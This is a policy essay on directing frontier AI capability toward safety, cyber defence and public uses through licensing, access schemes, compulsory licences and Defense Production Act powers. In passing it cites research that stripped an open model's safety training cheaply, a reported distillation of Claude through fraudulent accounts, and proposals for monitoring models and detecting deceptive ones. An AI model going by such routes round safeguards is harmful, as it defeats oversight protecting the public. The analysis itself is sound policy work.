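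Biology is also where the fourth criterion rules out the most projects. The Institute for Progress cites research in which AI models designed working virus genomes and beat human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. It fears that some of these capabilities will favour attackers because countermeasures take too long to develop.

A developer can restrict a life-science model by letting only approved researchers run it or by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. The Arc Institute took the second approach with Evo 2, a genome model trained without viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. But it published the weights, and other researchers later recovered some of the missing ability by training the model on viral genomes. Restricting access is therefore safer for the riskiest work, although fewer scientists can then use the model.

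### Public services

Public agencies can already use general-purpose models to summarise documents, translate letters, draft replies and modernise old software. In late 2024 the British government gave an AI assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation by the government's business department found no firm evidence that such savings had made staff more productive. Today's models are much stronger, but drafting a letter faster helps little if it then waits two weeks for approval.

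Price is often a minor obstacle to government use of AI. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to US federal agencies for $1 for one year. Agencies also need security approval, staff who can spot a wrong answer, and records that a model can read. The US government spends about 80% of its roughly $100 billion technology budget on running and maintaining existing systems, some of them decades old. Officials must also be able to explain why an agency refused someone a benefit, which is difficult if the reason came from a model.

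Extra chips would therefore do little for a town council or a rural clinic. A few engineers who spent a year connecting its records and training its staff could do much more, and they would add little risk because they could use existing models. Cyber defence can also help public services. One of the flaws Anthropic has disclosed was in DHIS2, the open-source software that many poorer countries use to manage health data.

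### When safety work speeds up the danger

The main objection to this approach is that much safety and defence work is dual use, so it also makes models more capable or helps attackers. For example, Chen and colleagues published the software that ran their agents, and a developer who replaced its safety tests with capability tests would have a small automated AI laboratory. Attackers can use the same flaw-finding models as cyber defenders, and can compare a program before and after a repair to find the flaw.

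Supporters reply that these capabilities are coming anyway, so defenders should use them first. Anthropic argued in May that many companies would soon have models like Mythos, and by August OpenAI had its own model with strong hacking skills. But a head start helps only if defenders use it. The 4,458 reported flaws without a known repair would be useful to anyone who stole the reports.

Developers can also share a model's results without sharing the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that business customers receive the results of Mythos 5 code scans but can't use the model directly. This makes misuse harder but doesn't reduce the capability inside the laboratory.

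A third reply is that a safety project can have side effects and still do more good than harm. If it brings a defence forward by a year and a dangerous capability by a month, the public gains eleven months. Nobody can measure these effects that precisely, and a laboratory has an interest in judging its own projects generously. Still, some cases are easy to tell apart. Repairing software with an existing model advances the frontier very little, while a new training method that makes every later model more reliable could advance it a lot. The objection therefore applies most strongly to general alignment research in a laboratory that is still racing to train its next model. Pacing would weaken the objection, because the laboratory couldn't put each improvement straight into a stronger system.

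### Matching resources to uses

The ratings below are rough judgements from this evidence.

| Use | Undersupplied by the market | Helps defenders | What limits it | Risk of advancing dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing open-source software | High | High, once users install the repair | Skilled reviewers | Low with existing models |
| Studying rare or slow alignment failures | Fairly high | High | Good tests and expert judgement | Moderate |
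| Detecting new diseases | High | High | Samples, sequencing and public-health staff | Low |
| Designing vaccines and drugs | Mixed | Mixed | Trials, manufacturing and data | High for models that can design viruses |
| Helping poorly served public agencies | High | Low | Old systems and staff time | Low |

Laboratories should assign engineers to software repair first, because there is work ready to be done and many engineers already have the skills. Long alignment experiments are the best use for large blocks of chips, provided that the laboratory does not use findings that would also raise capabilities in its next training run. Disease detection and vaccines mostly need money for samples, staff, trials and factories, so a laboratory that offers only compute will not speed up their slowest steps.

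## Using licences to open and steer the capability

A software maintainer can't use a restricted model to repair code until the laboratory that owns the model agrees. The laboratory usually gives permission through a licence, but the word "licence" covers three different things.

A government that requires a permission licence can delay a new model until safety work has caught up. A laboratory can use access licences to give defenders a model months before anyone else. A compulsory licence lets hospitals or universities use a laboratory's technology without its consent, usually for a set fee.

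### The Atomic Energy Act of 1954

Congress made nuclear technology a government monopoly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, controlled the country's reactors and the material that could fuel them or go into bombs. Most information about reactors was automatically secret unless the AEC released it. Companies could run nuclear plants for the government but couldn't own them.

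President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful uses in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, and Congress rewrote the law the following August. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors if the AEC licensed them. A company needed a construction permit, then an operating licence, which could last up to 40 years. The government kept ownership of the fuel and leased it to companies until 1964, when Congress allowed private ownership.

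Companies couldn't make much use of the right to build reactors without learning how they worked, so in 1955 the AEC began issuing access permits. These let companies with security-cleared staff study secret data relevant to civilian power. The AEC also declassified a great deal of reactor research for an international conference in Geneva that summer.

Patents were another worry, because a few government contractors had a long head start and might have patented the essential technology. The 1954 act allowed the AEC to order the owner of an important civilian patent to license it to others for a reasonable royalty. This power applied to patents filed in the first five years, though Congress later extended it. The AEC seems never to have used it, and two experienced contractors, General Electric and Westinghouse, later supplied most American reactors.

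Utilities still had little reason to build nuclear plants, because coal was cheap and nobody knew what a reactor would cost. The AEC itself owned the reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, the country's first full-scale nuclear power station. The reactor grew out of a design for an aircraft carrier and began supplying electricity in December 1957. From 1955 the AEC also helped utilities build their own demonstration reactors. It did research for them for free, waived its fuel-use fees for up to seven years, and paid for technical information from the projects.

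The last obstacle was liability. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per accident, while an AEC study in 1957 put the property damage from a very unlikely worst case at $7 billion. Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million, or 8% of the study's worst-case estimate. If damage exceeded the cap, victims would have had to depend on Congress for more money.

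By 1975 more than fifty power reactors were operating in the United States, so the licences, with a lot of help from the other measures, had opened the technology to industry. But the AEC had to promote nuclear power as well as license it. In 1956 it let a group of companies start building an experimental reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers doubted that anyone had shown the reactor would be safe there. Some of the fuel melted in 1966, without harming the public. In 1974 Congress gave promotion and licensing to separate agencies.

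Sharing nuclear technology abroad did more serious harm. The United States trained foreign scientists, supplied research reactors and released details of how to extract plutonium from used fuel. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974.

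In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found a wider pattern in which countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Other researchers dispute how much of this the aid caused, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor. The aid also gave the supplying countries some right to inspect what they had supplied. Eisenhower's initiative led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors still visit nuclear sites.

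The comparison with AI fails because the companies start from different positions. The 1954 act gave companies a right they had lacked, so they had a reason to apply for licences and accept the conditions. AI laboratories can already train almost any model they like, and a permission licence would take away some of that freedom.

### Permission to train: Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed regulating AI much as aviation is regulated. A qualified outside body would test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could do the testing itself or license private testers, and it could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei wanted to limit this power to those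 four risks and protect it against political favouritism. He thought that much stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

By November he wanted the power to block training as well as release. Mathur reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and that regulators could stop either if they judged the risks unacceptable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, calls the result close to "a license to train", because an agency could stop a training run without showing that danger was imminent.

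Parekh also writes that Amodei has changed how he would set the limit. In September Amodei considered either capping the compute that companies may spend on making models more capable or blocking models that cross capability thresholds without matching safety measures. He now prefers thresholds, because they let a company keep advancing if it makes its models safer. A compute cap would be easier to check, but a company could stay under it and still build a dangerous model by using its compute more efficiently.

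Amodei's other main proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model with significantly greater capabilities may help build its successors. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares it to a "control rod" in a reactor. Even if a laboratory could design and train each successor instantly, a 60-day wait would limit it to about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. Much would depend on how "significantly" is defined, since a laboratory could avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several small ones.

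During the wait, the laboratory could still use its best model for safety research, vaccine design or software repair, but it could also simply sell access to it. A permission licence that only forbids things would therefore free resources without directing them to any particular use. To redirect them, a regulator would have to add a condition to the licence, such as requiring the laboratory to reserve part of the new model's running time for public-interest users until the wait was over. None of the main proposals seems to include such a condition.

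OpenAI published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could relax over time. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. For the first, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

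OpenAI thinks that perplexity, combined with other tests, is the most promising way to set these thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a lower score is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to dispute, provided companies all use the same text and adjust for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing code or breaking into computers without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a threshold based on perplexity alone could miss that progress.

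Parekh points out that OpenAI names no government role or means of enforcement. Without an enforcer, each company would decide whether its own safeguards were adequate, much as it does now.

Amodei's plan has an enforcer, but Mowshowitz doubts that the plan's tests and risk reports would have much force. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company could follow the letter of a reporting rule without taking it seriously. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework to comply with California law and a separate policy that it actually works from. Companies would find it harder to treat the reports as paperwork if a regulator could refuse permission based on an auditor's findings.

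Critics who want a ban think the plan allows too much. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, who wants to outlaw any AI "too powerful for humans to control". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that the plan gives too much power to regulators and the largest laboratories. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that laboratories with large legal teams would write the rules and keep everyone else out, and that Amodei never explains how to keep the officials in check. Amodei does ask for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but that wouldn't stop large companies from influencing the rules.

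### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. A few days later, a bipartisan group of House members released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Mollenkamp, Roll Call). The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing their own laws on AI development. The group turned the part on dangerous models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

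The bill's duties grow with the size of the developer, and each larger class also has the duties of the smaller ones. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which describes the bill as introduced.

| Developer | Revenue and AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents |
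| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 100,000 chips would reach that total in about a month.

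The FRONTIER Act would require the organisations that assess the largest AI developers to hold a licence, but the developers themselves could train and release models without asking permission. An assessor that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend work on the model with a temporary emergency order. Under a permission licence, a developer would instead have to show that its model was safe before going ahead.

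The thresholds partly answer Le Pogam's objection. A start-up with little revenue would not have to pay for continuous assessment, even if it trained a frontier model. But a small company can publish dangerous weights too. Exempting small developers protects competition only while dangerous models remain expensive to build, so the regulator would need to revise the thresholds as training became cheaper. The bill would let officials raise them by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them.

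Each of the largest developers would also choose its own assessor, and presumably pay it. An assessor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, much as the AEC had a reason to approve the reactors it was promoting. The sponsors evidently saw this problem, because the bill would require yearly reports to Congress on whether the assessors are independent of the industry.

Other bills go further. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September. The act would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress sets up a federal agency to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards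 are in place. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would instead create a process, led by the government's standards institute, for testing and verifying models.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little agreement in Congress and continued opposition from Trump. Democrats then won both houses in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities from January at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a permission licence would need at least four Republican votes there. If the president vetoed it, supporters would need two thirds of each chamber, which is more than the Democrats will hold in either.

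The FRONTIER Act may also lose its bipartisan authorship. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. The original version would have prevented states from adding their own rules on safety reports, audits and incidents. Her version would override only weaker state laws, and would require disclosures and audits of AI systems that help build new ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says that Trahan published a summary of the changes on 19 November but had not released the bill text a week later.

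The new approach to state law is close to what Amodei wants. He also thinks a company that complies with the rules should remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Congress offered nuclear companies nearly the opposite bargain in 1957, because it had to tempt utilities into an industry that didn't yet exist. AI laboratories, by contrast, are already spending tens of billions of dollars without a liability cap.

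### Choosing who may use a restricted model

A laboratory can offer access licences without waiting for Congress. In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, described how a developer might do this for models with strong hacking capabilities. Its strategy, called differential access, is to arrange access so that defenders gain more than attackers. The Institute complained that developers usually ask how criminals could misuse a capability and then withhold it from everyone. Attackers may still get a similar capability from an open or stolen model, and defenders then fall behind.

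The developer first assesses how dangerous the model's skills are. It then considers whether each possible user could keep the model secure, and how many people depend on that user's work. For low-risk skills, the Institute recommends promoting access as widely as possible, even by publishing the weights. For riskier skills, it recommends identity checks and monitoring, with priority for users such as software suppliers, whose repairs protect all their customers. Only a few carefully vetted defenders should have access to the most dangerous skills, roughly those of a government's own hackers.

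A small hospital would probably fail that last test, even though criminals often attack hospitals. The Institute suggests that a government or another trusted operator run a service for organisations that can't have the model. The operator would stage realistic attacks on the hospital's network and give the findings to the staff, who would still need help with the repairs.

Anthropic invited the first users of its Mythos model. For Project Glasswing, it named about a dozen organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to about forty more that build or maintain critical software. This was a sensible way to protect many people quickly, since billions of devices run those organisations' code.

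OpenAI relied more on identity checks. In its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, individuals could verify their identity, companies could apply for whole teams, and people who wanted fewer restrictions faced further vetting. OpenAI said in April that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Checking identity lets in far more people than invitations do, but it gives little evidence of what a person intends to do with the model.

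Independent researchers can pass OpenAI's checks, and large software firms were the obvious candidates for Anthropic's invitations. The organisations most likely to go without access are those with important systems and few experts, such as water companies, schools and clinics, along with most institutions in poorer countries. Many of these wouldn't know how to use the model. A laboratory would do better to license a security firm or public agency that agrees to serve a certain number of them.

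The laboratory also has its own interests when it picks users. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, while a security start-up that wants access may sell a product that competes with the laboratory's own. There is no public evidence that either laboratory has excluded an applicant for this reason. Publishing the criteria and letting rejected applicants appeal to an outside body would make such an exclusion easier to detect.

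*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, decide who can use AI systems, instead of the laboratories. It would sort systems into three classes. Anyone could use and download systems meant for learning. Systems for research and business would require registration as they became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, and every use would be recorded. A system's most worrying feature would determine its class, so a developer couldn't avoid the strictest rules by calling a powerful model educational.

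Nobody has tried the scheme, and the independent body would have to classify new models about as fast as laboratories produce them. The scheme's hardest rule is a ban on publishing the weights of frontier models. Toh and Jain accept that open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages, audit it and avoid dependence on a few suppliers. They reply that a developer loses control of a downloaded copy, and they cite research that stripped the safety training from a large open model using less than $200 of computing power.

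That is a good reason to withhold the weights of models with truly dangerous skills, but not to restrict all open models. A narrow rule would let a developer publish a model if outside testers removed its safeguards and found it no more dangerous than the models already available. The rule would have limited reach, because an American law can't recall weights that a Chinese company has published.

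Even hosted access can let outsiders copy a model's capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. Such fraud is easier to detect among a smaller pool of verified users. A laboratory can also limit how much each user may ask and cut off anyone who breaks the terms, which nobody could do with the nuclear knowledge that spread through Atoms for Peace.

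Access licences could also do more to steer the work. A laboratory could offer a discount to users who repair open-source software, or require partners to install fixes within a set time. A partner that used its access only to protect its own products would then lose that access to one that protected more people.

### What compulsory licences did for patents

Governments have forced companies to share technology before, and economists have measured some of the results. In the best-known case, Bell, the company that ran most of the American telephone system, settled a competition lawsuit in January 1956 by agreeing to let any American company use its existing patents free of charge. The agreement covered nearly 8,000 patents, about 1.3% of all US patents then in force. Many came from Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor.

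Martin Watzinger and three co-authors studied the settlement in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). They counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's, a rough measure of how much new work built on them. They compared this with citations of similar patents with other owners, from the same years and technical fields. After the settlement, citations of Bell's patents rose by about 17% relative to the comparison group, and young and small companies accounted for much of the increase.

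The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications. Bell still owned most of the telephone network and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so rival equipment makers had few customers even with free use of Bell's patents. The settlement also kept Bell out of most other industries. This may have encouraged newcomers there, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of freeing the patents.

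Something similar could happen in AI. Free access to a laboratory's methods wouldn't give a new company the computing power or customers to challenge that laboratory. But it might let researchers in medicine or agriculture do useful work with methods the laboratory had never tried in those fields, which matters more for redirection than new competition would.

Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena examined an earlier case in *Compulsory Licensing* (2012). During the First World War, the US government seized German companies' patents, and from 1919 American firms could obtain licences to use them. Moser and Voena analysed nearly 130,000 chemical patents by American inventors between 1875 and 1939, comparing narrow fields in which American firms had licensed a German patent with related fields in which none had. Patenting by Americans rose by about 20% more in the licensed fields.

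The effect appeared slowly and was strongest from the late 1920s onwards. American companies couldn't learn how to run a chemical plant just by reading German patents. During the war, the US government had built a plant in Alabama to make ammonia by a version of Germany's Haber process, but never got it to work properly. DuPont later recruited chemists from the German company Bayer to learn how to make dyes.

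A company may do less research if it expects to have to share the results. In a 2017 study of German firms whose patents Americans had licensed, Jörg Baten, Nicola Bianchi and Moser found that the firms patented more afterwards in the affected fields, perhaps because they faced stronger competition. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a single wartime seizure of patents. An AI laboratory that expected to hand over every new method might still spend less on research, or hide its best work more carefully.

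### Why weights and know-how are harder to license

A patent suits compulsory licensing because its owner has already published the invention, so the government only has to stop the owner from suing people who use it. AI laboratories keep their most valuable methods as trade secrets, so a government would have to make them disclose those methods first. The government would struggle to tell whether a laboratory had left out a crucial detail. The disclosure would also be permanent, because a method shared with many licensees would soon stop being secret.

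A licensee that received a model's weights wouldn't need to learn how the laboratory made them, but it would get the model's dangerous capabilities along with the useful ones. If thieves copied the weights from the least secure licensee, cancelling its licence wouldn't restore the laboratory's control. To prevent this, a government would have to exclude the organisations with the weakest security, which often need the most help.

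Much of the remaining know-how exists only in employees' heads. Bell understood this when it voluntarily licensed the transistor in 1952. Companies paid a $25,000 advance on royalties, and in return Bell's engineers spent more than a week teaching them how to make transistors and showed them a working factory. To transfer know-how, an AI licence would need to include similar help from a laboratory's researchers, who would have to leave other work to provide it.

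The US government may also have to pay a company that it forces to give up trade secrets, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. For a leading laboratory's training methods, the compensation could be enormous and very hard to calculate.

Two narrower kinds of compulsory licence look more practical. The first would cover use of a model but let the laboratory keep the weights. A laboratory that sold a model to banks, for example, would also have to serve approved hospitals, universities and public agencies at a regulated price. It could cut off anyone who misused the model. The price would have to cover the cost of running the model, or the laboratory would have an incentive to provide a slow and unreliable service.

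The second would cover safety findings, and American pesticide law offers a precedent. A company that wants to sell a pesticide must submit expensive safety tests. After a period of exclusive use, a rival can rely on those tests instead of repeating them if it offers to pay the first company a share of their cost. An arbitrator sets the amount if the two can't agree.

A similar rule could require a laboratory to give other developers, for a fee, a method for detecting deception in models or records of how its safeguards failed. Regulators would have to withhold findings that mainly help attackers. Those developers would also need enough detail to reproduce the work, including the software and the failed attempts, because a short description could leave them as stuck as the engineers in Alabama.

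## Government orders, contracts and public programmes

A compulsory licence covers only what a laboratory has already made. A government that wants new work done, such as a year of alignment research or repairs to hospital software, has to order it, buy it or run it as a public programme.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The strongest American power of this kind is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Truman signed in 1950, during the Korean War. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let four of the act's seven parts expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property. The president can no longer use the act to seize a data centre, but he can still use it to give companies orders, pay them to expand, demand information and help them cooperate.

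Most of the past uses in this table come from Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) and AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). The last column shows how each power might apply to a frontier laboratory.

| Power | Past use | Possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Put government orders ahead of other customers' | Food, water and power repairs after Hurricane Maria in 2017 | Immediate access to a model or to rented chips |
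| Make a company accept a contract, or share out materials, services and facilities | Rationing of aluminium and copper during the Korean War | Reserving part of a data centre for safety work |
| Offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments | Medical supplies, munitions and minerals | Buying chips for public use |
| Require information | Biden's 2023 rules on reporting AI safety tests, since repealed | Reports on how laboratories use their compute |
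| Sponsor voluntary agreements between companies | Sharing out medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic | Dividing up safety research between rivals |

The Defense Production Act applies well beyond the armed forces. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* quotes the act's definition of national defence, which includes energy, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Defending hospitals or water systems against cyberattack would probably qualify, but a project to understand Alzheimer's disease probably wouldn't.

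A priority order puts the government ahead of other customers, but the agency must still pay the usual price. The company can't charge extra for priority. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the act since fiscal 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic. Congress must also normally approve any package of purchases and subsidies worth more than $50 million to fix a single shortage, an amount that a laboratory with a compute budget of $50 billion a year spends in about nine hours.

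Voluntary agreements may be the most useful of these powers for redirection, although they compel nobody. Rival laboratories that agreed among themselves to slow down, or to divide up safety research, could face a competition lawsuit. The companies have a legal defence if the government sponsors the agreement and the attorney general finds that nothing less restrictive would work.

That power is permanent, but most of the others expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the text for a stopgap spending law, moved the next expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

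A longer renewal might come with tighter limits. In April a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the act to 2031 but let the president give priority orders only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The president would then need one of those declarations to order a laboratory to put safety research ahead of its paying customers.

### Whether an order could move compute or research

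Lawyers closely examined how far the Defense Production Act reaches over AI in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use it in a dispute over military use of Anthropic's Claude. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that the government's authority under the act depends on what it demands. His analysis concerns military demands, but much of it also applies to civilian ones.

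Priority access to an existing product is relatively easy for a government to obtain. Agencies regularly place priority orders for software and computing services, so a health agency could probably move ahead of other customers to have Claude scan hospital software. The order would delay service to those customers, some of which might be hospitals.

Reserving part of a laboratory's compute would be much less certain. The act lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence, which seems broad enough to cover a data centre. But James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used this power since the Korean War. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* argues that the act could do a lot for AI but that allocation is better kept for emergencies.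 The president would also need to find that compute was scarce and essential to national defence, and that he couldn't get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Scarcity would be fairly easy to show in 2026, but it would be harder to show that national defence depended on alignment research.

An order to carry out new research would be legally weaker still. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, believe they can make a company accept a contract for something it doesn't normally supply. Baker thinks Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to allow this. The Commerce Department's rules let a company refuse an order for "a service not performed" unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic and OpenAI perform alignment research, but mostly for themselves, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as a service they perform.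 The government could reply that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Courts have recently been sceptical of presidents who find sweeping powers in vague laws, which would help a laboratory challenging the order.

A safety order would avoid some of the objections to the Pentagon's threat. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told AP that no president had used the act to force a company to make a product it considered unsafe. One of Rozenshtein's free-speech objections to forced retraining is that it would make a developer express values it rejects, which an order to test a model for hidden flaws would not do.

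The government would have trouble getting good research even with a lawful order, though it could commandeer chips much more easily. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, argues that coercion has limits because researchers' know-how is unwritten. The government can order a company to perform a contract, but the company's best researchers can resign, or turn up and do nothing original.

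The government may not need to win these arguments. Baker observed that the availability of a power is sometimes enough to get a company to cooperate. That may help an agency with a reasonable request, but a company can also give in to an unlawful demand before a judge has reviewed it.

### Patents and secrecy

Federal law also lets the US government use any patented invention without the owner's permission, or authorise a contractor to use it. The owner can sue for reasonable compensation but can't stop the use. As with the DPA, threatening to use this power can be enough. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary threatened to buy generic versions of the antibiotic Cipro, and its maker, Bayer, cut the government's price from $1.77 a pill to 95 cents.

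This power would do little to widen access to frontier AI, because it doesn't give anyone the right to see trade secrets or obtain model weights.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the patent office forbid an inventor to publish or discuss an invention if an agency believes disclosure would harm national security. About 6,000 of these secrecy orders are in force, and inventors can claim compensation. The orders apply only to inventions in patent applications, so they don't cover most of what AI laboratories do. Officials can also classify government-funded research, but no general law makes privately developed AI research secret the way the Atomic Energy Act did for reactor data.

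Congress could pass a law requiring secrecy for some AI research. Secrecy would make sense for a method of designing viruses, but it would be counterproductive for most safety research. Much of the value of a technique for catching deceptive models comes from other laboratories adopting it, and secrecy would delay that, as it delayed astronomers' use of laser guide stars.

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) lists the DPA among the most promising existing powers for overseeing AI, along with export controls, emergency economic powers, consumer protection law and conditions on federal money. Of these, conditions on federal money are the most direct way to get particular work done, because a laboratory must agree to do the work to get the money.

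### Buying safety and defence work

The Institute for Progress wants CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to sign contracts with frontier laboratories. Its examples are subsidising compute for alignment teams, installing technology to control models and verify what companies are doing, and strengthening the teams that monitor models. It also wants CAISI to place staff inside the companies, where they could see major projects and internal uses of new models.

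CAISI is far too small for this. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026. The Institute proposes a minimum of $84 million a year and 184 staff, and says that managing a response to automated AI research would probably take much more. Another think tank, the America First Policy Institute, suggested $50 million to $100 million.

The $84 million is the centre's whole proposed budget, and only part of it would go to compute for alignment teams. If each of the 184 employees cost $250,000 a year, which is a guess, staff would cost $46 million and leave $38 million for everything else. That $38 million would pay for the AI use of about 22 researchers if each spent as much as OpenAI's heaviest AI users, about $7,000 a day. The full $84 million is less than two days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

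A subsidy this small can't change a laboratory's priorities, and a laboratory might use it to replace money it was already spending on alignment. CAISI would get more for its money by buying things that laboratories have little reason to produce, such as tests for rare failures. The contract should require the laboratory to publish the results unless they would help attackers. It should also state how many people and chips the laboratory already devotes to similar work, so that CAISI pays only for an increase. Universities and independent testers may offer better value for much of this work if the laboratory gives them access to its models.

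Defensive work is easier to specify, because a buyer can check whether a repair works. An agency could pay a laboratory or a security firm to fix a list of open-source programs that hospitals use, and withhold part of the payment until the hospitals install the fixes. The Treasury already runs a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which pairs companies and infrastructure operators with federal agencies to find and patch flaws.

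Gold Eagle also depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), industry groups told Congress in July that the clearinghouse would be at risk without this protection. The law lapsed briefly in late 2025 and again in early 2026, and the latest extension runs only to December. Renewing it for several years would cost almost nothing and would probably help the clearinghouse more than a small grant.

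### What public programmes have built

Public programmes let a government choose what research is done. The largest American one is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department is connecting the supercomputers, scientific data and robotic facilities of its 17 national laboratories so that scientists can use AI across all of them. Within months the department had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

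These agreements redirect some frontier capability to science, because national laboratory staff get models and help from the companies' engineers. But the companies gain a prestigious customer, and they haven't said whether anyone had to leave capability research to serve it. The mission isn't purely civilian, since its order lists national security as an aim and three of the laboratories design nuclear weapons. Congress pulled the Technology Reinvestment Project back towards defence in the 1990s, and something similar could happen here.

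Providing computing power for research is a more modest kind of programme. The US National Science Foundation has run a pilot since 2024 that gives academics time on government and company machines. Britain built a supercomputer, Isambard-AI, with 5,448 advanced chips, about a twentieth of the number in a 100,000-chip training cluster. That is plenty for studying open models or building tests but not enough to reproduce the training of a frontier model, so academics who want to study the newest models still depend on the laboratories.

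The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, funds alignment research directly. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, partly because OpenAI and other companies contributed. It pays researchers in universities, nonprofits and companies, many of whom could not otherwise afford the work. Of these programmes, it comes closest to funding the safety research that redirection is meant to produce.

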